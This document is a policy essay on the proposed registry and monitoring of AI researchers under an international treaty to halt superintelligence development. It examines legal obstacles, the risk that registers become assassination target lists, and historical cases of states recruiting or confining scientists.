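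An honest answer in an interview could get a researcher punished. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give answers that could help convict them. Innocent researchers might refuse too, on a lawyer's advice, and inspectors could not tell them from the guilty. A government could promise not to use the answers in court, but an American promise would not bind Chinese prosecutors. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that fear of prosecution abroad does not give a person the right to stay silent.

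### Ideas that are secret from birth

The draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict speech by barring members from encouraging or sharing prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing it. A footnote suggests that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher suggests that high-risk researchers could register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication.

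Scientists object to suppressing results because they find errors by criticising each other's published work, and because nobody outside the reviewing body could check whether a suppressed result was really dangerous. Supporters can point out that scientists have sometimes accepted limits, as when biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA. But those rules were voluntary, and the biologists wrote them themselves. A ban on "encouraging" research is also vague and could cover a professor who tells students that the treaty is a mistake.

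By default, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts information about making nuclear weapons from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen working alone. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Scher and colleagues cite this doctrine as a precedent for restricting AI research, but acknowledge that its constitutionality is unresolved.

In 1979 the courts came close to settling whether "born secret" violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge blocked publication in March, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information.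 The government dropped the case before a higher court ruled on the question, and *The Progressive* published the article.

Both sides can cite the case. A judge was willing to stop publication when the danger seemed great enough, but the order failed because other people could find the same information. AI methods would be harder to contain, since thousands of people already know them and many are in public software.

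US courts have already considered whether the government can require a licence to publish software. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, and he sued. A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and two of three appeal judges agreed in 1999. They objected that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no review by a court. The appeals court then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did, so the ruling never became binding. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about source code in 2000.

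A review of AI papers before publication would be more likely to survive a challenge in American courts if it had precise criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal. Free-speech protection for code may not extend to model weights, which are long lists of numbers that people don't read to learn ideas.

### European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to have a legal basis for using personal data and to collect no more than they need. It also normally lets people see and correct the data an organisation holds about them. A European laboratory that sent staff records to inspectors would have to comply.

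EU data protection law mostly would not apply to an intelligence agency compiling its own watch list, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. But in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments could not use this exemption to make telecoms companies store everyone's communications data indefinitely. They could order general storage only during a serious threat to national security, for a limited time and subject to independent review. An order for laboratories to hand over staff files might face similar conditions.

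An international agreement would not remove the problem. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice blocked a planned agreement on sending airline passengers' data to Canada because parts of it did not protect passengers' rights well enough. A treaty that sent researchers' files to Washington and Beijing would probably face a harder legal challenge.

National security agencies remain subject to the European Convention on Human Rights, but its court in Strasbourg has accepted secret personnel files. Torsten Leander, a Swedish carpenter, lost a job at a naval museum in 1979 because of a police file he was not allowed to see. He lost his case in 1987 because the judges found Sweden's safeguards adequate. Ten years later the Swedish government admitted there had been no good reason to treat him as a security risk, and compensated him.

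### Watched for what they know

Governments usually watch people who are suspected of wrongdoing or who have applied for access to secrets. A register of AI researchers would include people in neither group. They learned their skills legally, and many would have left the field because the treaty required it.

The nearest ordinary precedent is the FBI's screening of everyone in the United States who works with certain dangerous germs and toxins, whether or not it suspects them of anything. But that screening depends on access to the material, so a biologist who moves to other work leaves the programme even though she still knows how to grow anthrax. If inspectors tracked employment as Article IX of the MIRI draft suggests, an AI researcher could not leave the register by changing jobs. A halt lasting decades could keep them on it for the rest of their career.

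Scher and colleagues' best reply to the civil liberties objection is that monitoring a few thousand specialists now would spare everyone else from being monitored later. If algorithms kept improving, they argue, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

The argument is strong if monitoring specialists would stop the research, but weaker if a state can train replacements who are not on the register. DeepSeek's mostly home-grown staff suggests China could. The argument also supports the ban on research more than a permanent file on each person, since inspectors could enforce much of the ban by watching organisations.

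### Political repression and national origin

A government could use the same register to punish critics. Scher lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the ways bad actors could misuse his measures. An official who wanted to silence a professor could call her in for repeated interviews, search her files or tell her new employer that she was high-risk, all without proving a violation.

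Frazier gives the example of Nikolai Vavilov, a leading Soviet geneticist who travelled the world studying crops. By 1929 the Soviet government was keeping a record of his activities because it feared he was conspiring with its opponents. It arrested him in 1940, and he died in prison three years later.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, including the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a reason to prefer their treaty to no treaty, but it does not show that the treaty needs a register of named people. Negotiators could drop the register and keep the limits on chips.

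The group being monitored could also grow. The treaty's Research Controls division could change the definition of restricted research after the agreement took effect, and might extend it to other approaches such as connectomics, the mapping of connections between brain cells. The register could then include neuroscientists who had never trained a language model.

Officials might also select people by national origin. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids such discrimination, but a register can produce it unintentionally. An American list built from visa forms, for example, would contain only foreign researchers. Critics accused the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, of similar discrimination. A treaty could require both states to list people by the work they had done. Inspectors could then compare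 the register with model credits to see whether people of one background were over-represented.

### When a list of experts becomes a list of targets

In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, two political scientists describe a collection of nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to stop a rival from getting weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries did this, against nine nuclear programmes.

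Iran's envoy accused the head of the IAEA of making Iranian scientists into targets by naming them in a report, according to *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011). Assassins had killed several Iranian scientists before the report, so it could not have caused those deaths. The UN's 2007 sanctions list had also named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the IAEA had asked to interview, and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a nuclear scientist who later ran Iran's atomic energy agency. Abbasi-Davani survived a car bomb in 2010. A remote-controlled machine gun killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, in an attack widely attributed to Israel.

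The largest attack came during Israel's 12-day war with Iran in June 2025. Padovan recounts in *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* that Israeli intelligence had chosen ten senior scientists by November 2024 and tracked their homes and daily routines for months. On the first night it killed nine of them at home at the same time, so that none could warn the others, and it killed the tenth a few hours later.

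The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts 19 dead, including 11 whom Israel's military named. Ten of those 11 had held university posts. The other eight included one scientist's wife and an AI expert who may have died only because a bomb hit the building next door. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber survived a first strike, which killed his 17-year-old son, and died in a second.

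The killings continued when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Israel's military announced that it had killed the head of SPND, the organisation linked to Iran's nuclear weapons research, and one of his predecessors. In March, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Israel had killed two more nuclear scientists within days, according to Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026).

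An AI researcher may already have been a target, though nobody has shown it. In June 2026, Iranian state television accused Israel of killing Ali Ehsanian, an Iranian AI specialist who had died in Nice. Ben Ari (2026) noted in *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'* that the circumstances of his death were not public.

Israel evidently could find its targets without a treaty register, but one would have saved it much of the work. Under the MIRI draft's rule on unfiltered sharing, the United States and China would both receive any register. Article XII allows members, as a last resort, to use military force against a project to build superintelligence. The measures it lists target chips, facilities and other assets, not researchers. Even so, the two strongest members would each have a list of the other's experts and an argument under the treaty for using force.

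Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, argues that states turn to killing scientists when they believe their existence is threatened and have no military or diplomatic alternative. A working treaty would provide an alternative. The danger would be greatest if the treaty collapsed, because each side would still have the names of the other's researchers.

### Whether the killings delayed Iran's programme

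A state is more likely to attack researchers if it thinks such attacks work. Israel's ambassador to France said the June 2025 killings had set Iran back by years. The Institute for Science and International Security agrees that the losses were serious, because probably only a few people in such a secretive programme knew how all the parts fitted together. *We'll Go No More Enriching*, a 2026 opinion piece from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, makes a similar case, citing an Israeli assessment that possibly fewer than 40 people knew how to turn enriched uranium into a weapon. But it concedes that Iran might still manage to build a cruder bomb, and that other states could cite the killings to justify attacks on American and Israeli scientists.

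The sceptics point out that Iran has many more scientists. RUSI's *Can Iran still build nuclear weapons after the US bombing?* (2025) argues that killing some of them will not destroy the knowledge the country has built up over decades. The political scientists writing for Georgia Tech think such attacks may delay a programme but are unlikely to end it, and could make a government want nuclear weapons more.

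American intelligence estimates suggest a shorter delay than the ambassador did. According to a May 2026 Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, analysts thought before June 2025 that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards that it would need nine months to a year. That estimate did not change after the 2026 attacks, despite the further killings.

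The figures cannot show how much of the delay came from killing scientists, because the June attacks also wrecked Iran's three known working enrichment plants. They may also leave out the effect of lost expertise. David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, said the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. The evidence supports a delay of months, perhaps longer for a reliable weapon, but not an end to the programme.

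Killing AI researchers would probably cause a shorter delay, since newcomers learn quickly and AI systems increasingly do the work, but an attacker might not believe that. David Luan has estimated that fewer than 150 people could be trusted to lead a frontier training run, and a desperate government might conclude from this that a few deaths would matter a great deal.

The killings also damaged inspections. According to the German broadcaster DW, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and state television said this would last until the security of Iran's facilities and scientists was guaranteed. The law behind the suspension banned new cameras, access for inspectors and reporting to the agency, according to the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*. Padovan reports that Iran moved surviving scientists and their families to guarded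 villas and replaced those who taught at universities. An analyst tracking a list of researchers would find it hard to tell whether they were hiding from assassins or had joined a covert project.

### Protecting AI experts

Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, points out that the United States guards its chips, data, algorithms and energy supplies but has no clear plan for protecting its AI experts. He suggests adapting the witness protection programme. Most experts would refuse a new name, but the government could offer to move someone at high risk to a city with more police. The scheme would have to be voluntary, because the Constitution protects freedom of movement.

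He also proposes subsidies for laboratories that protect their staff, and a channel for experts to report foreign travel plans and threatening messages to the FBI and other agencies. Witness protection costs a little over $80,000 per person a year. At that price, protecting Luan's 150 leaders would cost $12 million a year, and protecting all 5,000 technical staff at leading companies would cost $400 million. Frazier expects protection to cost more for experts who stay in public life.

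International law forbids armed forces from targeting civilians in wartime unless those civilians take a direct part in hostilities. Frazier thinks it is unclear whether this exception covers an AI expert whose company does some military work, and wants governments to clarify the rule. An AI treaty could go further and forbid attacking anyone because of their research.

Protecting AI experts requires some of the same information as monitoring them, including where they live and when they travel. Frazier recognises that they would have to trust the government not to abuse this information. He suggests consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American agency. But President Trump dismissed three of its members in January 2025, leaving it without enough members to make formal decisions.

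### How much the safeguards would help

A narrow scope is the simplest safeguard. A treaty could register only people who had done specified technical work on a frontier training run, which would leave out students, annotators and most conference visitors. Fewer people would lose their privacy, and officials would find it harder to add a critic to the register. But the people still listed would be in greater physical danger, because an attacker would learn more from a list of 150 names than from one of 50,000.

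Judicial approval suits searches and the interception of messages, where judges can require officials to show grounds for suspicion. It offers less protection against a register, which covers everyone in a category regardless of suspicion. Judges also depend on what officials tell them. In 2019 the US Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four requests for secret court orders to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's election campaign. Judges had approved all four. In China, where the courts answer to the Communist Party, a researcher could expect even less protection.

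Automated review would protect privacy better, because the software would report only violations. But Scher warns that people might trick it and that inspectors would have to confirm it had checked everything. It would also make mistakes. If it reviewed the work of 5,000 honest researchers on 250 days a year and wrongly flagged one review in 1,000, it would produce 1,250 false alarms a year. If the errors were independent, about 22% of the researchers would be flagged at least once, and a person would then have to read their work. The same software could also search for political opinions if someone changed its instructions, so both states would need to approve every update.

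Expiry dates could apply to the whole system or to each name. Governments often renew whole systems that are due to expire. In 2008, Congress passed Section 702, a major foreign surveillance power, with an expiry date, and then extended it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Deleting each name a few years after the person left the field would be more useful, and inspectors would lose little because frontier skills go out of date quickly. But neither government could confirm that the other had deleted its copy.

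Monitoring organisations rather than individual researchers would avoid many of these problems. A laboratory could keep records of its meetings, code and computing work and show a selection to inspectors on request. Scher expects this to be more acceptable than resident auditors but to provide weaker evidence. Inspectors could still learn a good deal about declared work without keeping a file on each employee, but they would learn nothing about undeclared organisations.

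Scher also points out that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. Inspectors could check whether the systems were doing restricted research. However, his version would scan what users type as well as what the systems produce. It could shift monitoring from several thousand researchers to everyone who uses AI, unless the software immediately discarded everything unrelated to restricted research.

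### The objections that remain

Good safeguards could answer most of the privacy objection inside declared organisations. A treaty could also protect much scientific speech by defining forbidden research precisely and giving authors a quick appeal. These protections would do little for a researcher whose government ignored its own courts, and foreign inspectors would have little power to help.

No safeguard fully removes the physical danger to researchers, because a state cannot take back a list it has given to a rival. Inspectors could reduce the risk by leaving out home addresses and travel plans, and by letting the rival check names at a secure site without keeping a copy. A hostile intelligence officer could still memorise the most important names.

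The objection to monitoring people because of what they know applies most strongly to long-term tracking of former researchers. Such tracking would intrude on thousands of innocent people and would probably miss the small covert projects it is meant to catch, so it would be hard to defend as necessary or proportionate.

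## Whether monitoring drives researchers into state programmes

Personnel monitoring might also help create the covert projects that inspectors are looking for. Researchers who feel under suspicion may move to a country that wants them. A government that learns which specialists are hardest to replace may recruit them for secret work or shut them away from rivals. A ban on frontier research would leave thousands of experts without their usual work, which a covert project could offer them. Governments have done all of these things to scientists since the 1940s.

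### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China as a student in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military on rockets during the Second World War. In 1949 he became a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and reportedly applied for American citizenship.

The Army withdrew Qian Xuesen's security clearance in June 1950. According to Caltech's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*, the case against him rested on a 1938 Communist Party document with his name on it, and on an immigration form where he had denied belonging to any group that wanted to overthrow the government. Qian then prepared to travel to China. Officials seized his papers, which contained nothing classified, and detained him for two weeks. In 1951 the government ruled that he could be deported but forbade him to leave Los Angeles County,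 hoping his knowledge would be out of date by the time he left.

The restrictions lasted until August 1955, when the United States let Qian go in exchange for American pilots captured in the Korean War. Dan Kimball, who had tried to keep Qian in the country while under-secretary of the Navy, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". "I have no reason to come back," Qian said, according to the Nuclear Museum. He went on to lead China's missile programme.

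Qian had meant to deal with family matters in China and then return, so suspicion probably turned a visit into a permanent move. It is harder to judge how much China gained. The Soviet Union gave China missiles to copy in the late 1950s, and China would have had a missile programme without him, though perhaps a slower one. Of the 23 scientists who led China's strategic weapons programmes, 19 had studied or worked abroad, ten of them in the United States. Some had gone home by choice, including Deng Jiaxian, a leading designer of China's first atomic bomb, who left days after finishing his American doctorate in 1950.

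Confining Qian did not make him less useful. He spent part of the time writing *Engineering Cybernetics*, a textbook that reviewers considered a major contribution to control theory. An AI researcher's skills would normally go out of date faster than a rocket engineer's, but a treaty that halted frontier training would slow the progress that makes old skills obsolete.

American officials went on suspecting Qian long after he left. *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel* (Aftergood, 2008) describes a 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing that claimed Qian had taken technology from the Titan missile to China. But the first Titan contract dates from October 1955, a month after he sailed.

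### The China Initiative

People remember Qian for what he did after he left, so his case is a poor guide to how scientists usually react to suspicion. The China Initiative, which began in 2018, worried a much larger group. It produced only 77 cases by one count, and about two dozen of the people charged were academics, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Some of the prosecutions failed, including that of Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

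*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) studies how scientists of Chinese descent responded. It uses a database of scientific papers to identify people with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later from a foreign one. It also analyses an online survey that 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States answered between December 2021 and March 2022.

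*Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises the final results. The researchers counted 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021, and the yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621. Departures rose by 75% after the Initiative began. The share of leavers who went to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48% to 67%, so the number going there each year roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to about 1,760.

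In the survey, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the country. Among those with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of the people who planned to avoid grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms. Yet 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

These data cannot prove that the Initiative caused the departures. The survey was not a random sample, and worried people had more reason to answer it. The departure count includes students who had always planned to go home, and the number of Chinese students in the United States had been growing. The count also misses engineers who never publish, which matters for AI.

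Departures were already rising before 2018. If the 75% compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, and departures had grown by about 7% a year since 2010. At that pace, about 1,800 would have left in 2021, 800 fewer than did. The Initiative, the pandemic and China's growing spending on science may each explain some of those extra 800 departures.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) tested the cause more carefully. It used CVs that academics had posted online to compare the change among ethnically Chinese students with the change in a control group over the same years, which helps to separate the effect of American politics from that of the general rise of Chinese science. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who did enter became 4% less likely to stay after graduating.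 Many chose other English-speaking countries rather than China.

Much of this began around 2016, before the China Initiative. It also affected people whom investigators had little reason to target, such as ethnically Chinese scientists with no professional ties to China. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were responding to perceived hostility more than to any particular policy. They also found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 10% more likely to stop publishing. An analyst with a watch list might mistake some of those who stopped for recruits to a covert project.

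The evidence from computer science is less gloomy. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) looked at 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at American universities and found that about half had started after 2018, so universities were evidently still able to recruit. But the count excludes professors who had already left, which makes recent hiring look stronger than it was.

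Most Chinese scientists who earn science and engineering doctorates in the United States still stay there. Among those who graduated in the early 2000s, more than nine in ten were still in the country five years later. That share has since fallen to about 83%, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for top jobs in China this year.

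Suspicion therefore seems to drive some researchers away, but moving to a Chinese university is not the same as joining a secret programme, and none of these studies tracked anyone into one. The risk for a treaty is indirect. Each move gives China another specialist it could later recruit into such a programme, and its exit controls could then make it hard for that person to leave.

### When a government learns whom it needs

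In 1943 Germany began recalling scientists from the front to work on weapons. Werner Osenberg, an engineer who ran a research planning office, compiled a list of thousands of them. Near the end of the war, a laboratory technician found part of the list in a lavatory at the University of Bonn. American intelligence officers obtained it and used it to choose which rocket engineers to look for.

The United States brought in about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists under the programme later called Operation Paperclip, partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. It offered them contracts, and many became citizens. Wernher von Braun, who topped the Americans' list of rocket engineers, later led the design of the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon.

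The Soviet Union also began with offers. Helmut Gröttrup, one of von Braun's colleagues, accepted a Soviet job in 1945 partly because it let him stay in Germany with his family. Before dawn on 22 October 1946, in Operation Osoaviakhim, Soviet troops and secret police put more than 2,000 German specialists, including Gröttrup, and their families on trains to the Soviet Union. Gröttrup spent most of the next seven years on an island in a lake north-west of Moscow, where his team drew up rocket designs but took little part in the real programme. The Soviet Union had no reason to keep the Germans once its own engineers had learned what they knew.

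Confinement can also spread knowledge. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, helped develop a uranium centrifuge at a Soviet institute on the Black Sea. The Soviet Union released him in 1956, and he rebuilt the machine from memory in the United States. His work contributed to the European centrifuge technology that A. Q. Khan later took to Pakistan.

The Soviet Union kept its weapons scientists in closed cities, which did not appear on public maps and required a permit to enter. By the end of the Cold War, about 600,000 people lived in the nuclear ones. The state made confinement attractive with better housing and food. It also passed a law in 1945 to make scientists "the highest-paid professionals in the state", according to Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999).

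Soviet closed cities were large enough to see from the air, and American spy planes photographed some of them from 1957 onwards. A government could confine 150 AI researchers at a much smaller site, which would need only a guarded compound and a connection to a data centre.

These cases show what states do once they know who matters, but not whether states would learn much from a treaty register. China already selects AI specialists for travel controls, so it could recruit the same people today. The American government would learn more, because it has no complete list of its own citizens in frontier AI. A rival would learn the most, because foreigners can't easily see who does the crucial work inside a secretive company. The rival could then try to hire those people, and their own government might confine them to prevent it. Iran's guarded villas show that fear of a rival can bring scientists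 under tighter state control even when the state has no new project for them.

### Scientists without wages

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its successors could not pay the people who had built its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. Mid-level researchers earned about $100 a month, and institutes often paid them months late, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire the weapons scientists.

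Germany proposed an international fund in 1991, and the United States, Russia, the European Community and Japan agreed in November 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). Opponents in the Russian parliament said that its staff could use diplomatic status to spy and that its audits would give foreigners access to sensitive sites. The centre did not officially open until March 1994, after the worst of the fall in funding.

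The centre paid teams of former weapons scientists to do civilian research, such as making reactors safer or finding new uses for lasers. Each team proposed a project, officials in Moscow screened it, scientific advisers reviewed it, and each donor government chose which projects to support. The United States required at least 60% of a project's staff to have weapons experience. The centre paid grants directly to the scientists and let their institutes take only 10% for overheads. Its managers aimed to visit every project at least once a year, so the grants also gave foreigners a regular reason to see what the scientists were doing.

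By March 1996 the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) was supporting about 12,500 scientists and engineers, and its grants covered half of their working time on average. At Arzamas-16, the closed city where the Soviet Union designed its first atomic bomb, about 1,200 scientists were spending roughly half their time on ISTC projects. The US General Accounting Office pointed out that these scientists might spend the other half working on weapons. According to the National Research Council, ISTC officials replied that the centre aimed to make scientists less likely to sell their skills abroad and had never tried to stop Russia's weapons research.

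An AI treaty would have a harder aim, because it would also need researchers to stop doing restricted work for their own governments. A researcher on a half-time grant could spend the rest of their working time on a covert project.

The costs were modest. ISTC's *Annual Report 2012* gives a total of $868 million for 2,764 projects since 1994, or about $48 million a year. Of this, $541 million paid for grants to 75,180 scientists, an average of about $7,200 each. That equalled six years' pay at $100 a month, or about one year's pay for the many Russian scientists who, according to a 1999 Government Executive article, were by then earning about $7,000 a year.

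The centre also depended on the host government's goodwill. As Russia recovered, it needed less foreign money and signalled that it would withdraw. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* links the decision to Russian scientists' loss of political influence. In 2012 the centre was winding down its work in Russia and preparing to move its headquarters from Moscow to Kazakhstan.

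### Whether the grants kept scientists at home

For a decade nobody had good evidence that programmes like this worked. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) tested whether they did, using a survey of more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied.

*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a 2004 lecture by Ball, reports that about 21% of the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 25% among those without a Western grant and 12% among those with one. Scientists who had worked on weapons were as willing to go as the others.

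Ball and Gerber could not show that grants caused the whole difference. The best-connected scientists were probably more likely to win a grant, and they also had better prospects at home or in the West. The ISTC programme funded the survey that evaluated it. The nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who worried Western governments most. And many scientists who consider moving may never do so.

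Few former Soviet weapons scientists seem to have joined other states' weapons programmes, but the records are poor. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 scientists who had worked for Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons organisation, had left the former Soviet Union. They went to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and nobody knew how many had moved to countries that might want such weapons. A former director of a Biopreparat institute wrote that he was desperate for work in 1992 and had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

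A scientist could also pass on skills without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that Russian institutes were training foreign specialists, and noted that Russia had closed a course for Iranian students in St Petersburg in 1998. Employment tracking under an AI treaty might miss a researcher who kept a legal job and taught a covert team in the evenings.

Even if grants did halve the number of willing scientists, which would be a success for a cheap programme, the same reduction might not be enough for AI. If 12% of 5,000 frontier specialists were still willing to join a covert project, a recruiter could choose from 600 people. The survey respondents were also answering questions about working for foreign states, and they expressed a strong sense of duty to Russia. A scientist who would never work for Iran might willingly join a secret project for their own country.

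### Paying people who were already rich

Money had a large effect on Russian scientists because they had so little of it. AI researchers earn far more. Paying 5,000 frontier specialists even $500,000 each, the low end for senior engineers, would cost $2.5 billion a year, about 50 times the ISTC's average budget. Two great powers could afford it, but voters might object to paying people who are already rich. Some Americans complained in the 1990s that their government was supporting Russian scientists while laboratories at home laid off their own.

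A halt would probably lower AI salaries, which would reduce the bill. Former frontier researchers could still earn a good living as programmers or in finance, and few would be as desperate as the director who approached the Chinese embassy. They should therefore be less likely than Soviet scientists were to take covert work because they need money.

Payments under the treaty could not match a covert project's offers, however. A covert project could easily afford to offer 50 people $1 million a year each. Inspectors would not know which 50 it would approach, so the offer would have to be matched for all 5,000 specialists, which would cost $5 billion a year.

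A covert project could also let researchers keep working on the most capable models, which the treaty had banned. Some would miss that work more than the salary. The National Research Council's visitors to Russia found that grants helped partly because international recognition persuaded demoralised scientists that their work still mattered. An AI fund could have a similar effect by paying for ambitious permitted research, for example in medicine or on ways to verify what chips are doing. It could also hire former frontier researchers as auditors.

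Pay can therefore do only part of what it did in Russia. It could ease the transition and give people a reason to stay in touch with inspectors, but it would do little to stop a government from recruiting someone it wanted badly enough.

### How far a ban would shrink the field

The risk that a ban might push researchers into state programmes has to be weighed against the number who would stop frontier research. Scher guesses that frontier research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, because investors would withdraw and researchers would face prison and stigma. He gives no data or calculation for this range, and says it depends on whether enforcement is credible.

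A fall of that size is plausible for companies, because frontier training needs enormous investment and no bank or stock market would openly fund a crime. Such a fall would also far outweigh the effects of suspicion that Flynn and colleagues measured, so the risk of driving some people away is a weak argument against a ban as a whole.

But where the remaining effort goes matters more to a treaty than how much remains. If 1–10% of the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies continued their research, that would be 50 to 500 people. They might achieve little if they were scattered across the world and working on small clusters. DeepSeek needed only about 150 researchers and engineers for its V3 model, though, so a government that gathered most of the 500 could staff a serious project.

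A state may expand a programme it has agreed to ban. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its secret programme through Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Its scientists had little to fear from the law because they worked for the government that had signed the treaty. Scher cites the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who found in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Staff on a small covert project with a state's protection face a low chance of exposure and almost no chance of prison at home.

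Applying Scher's range to state programmes would assume that governments kept their word, which is what verification has to establish.

### Designs that raise or lower the risk

A treaty would do the most damage if officials chose whom to watch by nationality. An American agency that questioned mainly Chinese-born staff would probably drive away people who never intended to break the rules, since even scientists with no ties to China reacted to the hostility after 2016. Listing people by the work they have done would help avoid this. Researchers also need time to correct honest mistakes in their declarations without penalty, because fear of making errors on forms was the main reason scientists gave for avoiding federal grants.

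A ranking of researchers by importance would make it easier for governments to recruit or confine them. Inspectors could do most of their work with an unranked list of people and employers, and keep their own judgements about who matters most out of any file they share with governments.

Letting specialists take permitted jobs in any member state would lower the risk of driving them into state programmes, because their own government would have less power over them. The employment checks that Scher and colleagues propose are compatible with this as long as they only record moves. Preventing researchers from moving raises the risk, because it keeps them in the country whose government is most able to recruit them. It can also turn a loyal researcher into a hostile one, as it may have done with Qian.

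The ISTC opened more than two years after it was proposed, and Russian scientists went unpaid in the meantime. An AI fund would need money and approved projects on the day a ban took effect, because a covert project would find recruits most easily in the first few months. The fund should pay researchers directly, as the ISTC did, so that their government could not take the money away to force them into other work. Unlike the ISTC, it should pay for all of their time.

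These measures would help people who have a choice, but they would do very little for a researcher whose own government ordered them into a secret laboratory. A government could give that order without a treaty register or a ban.
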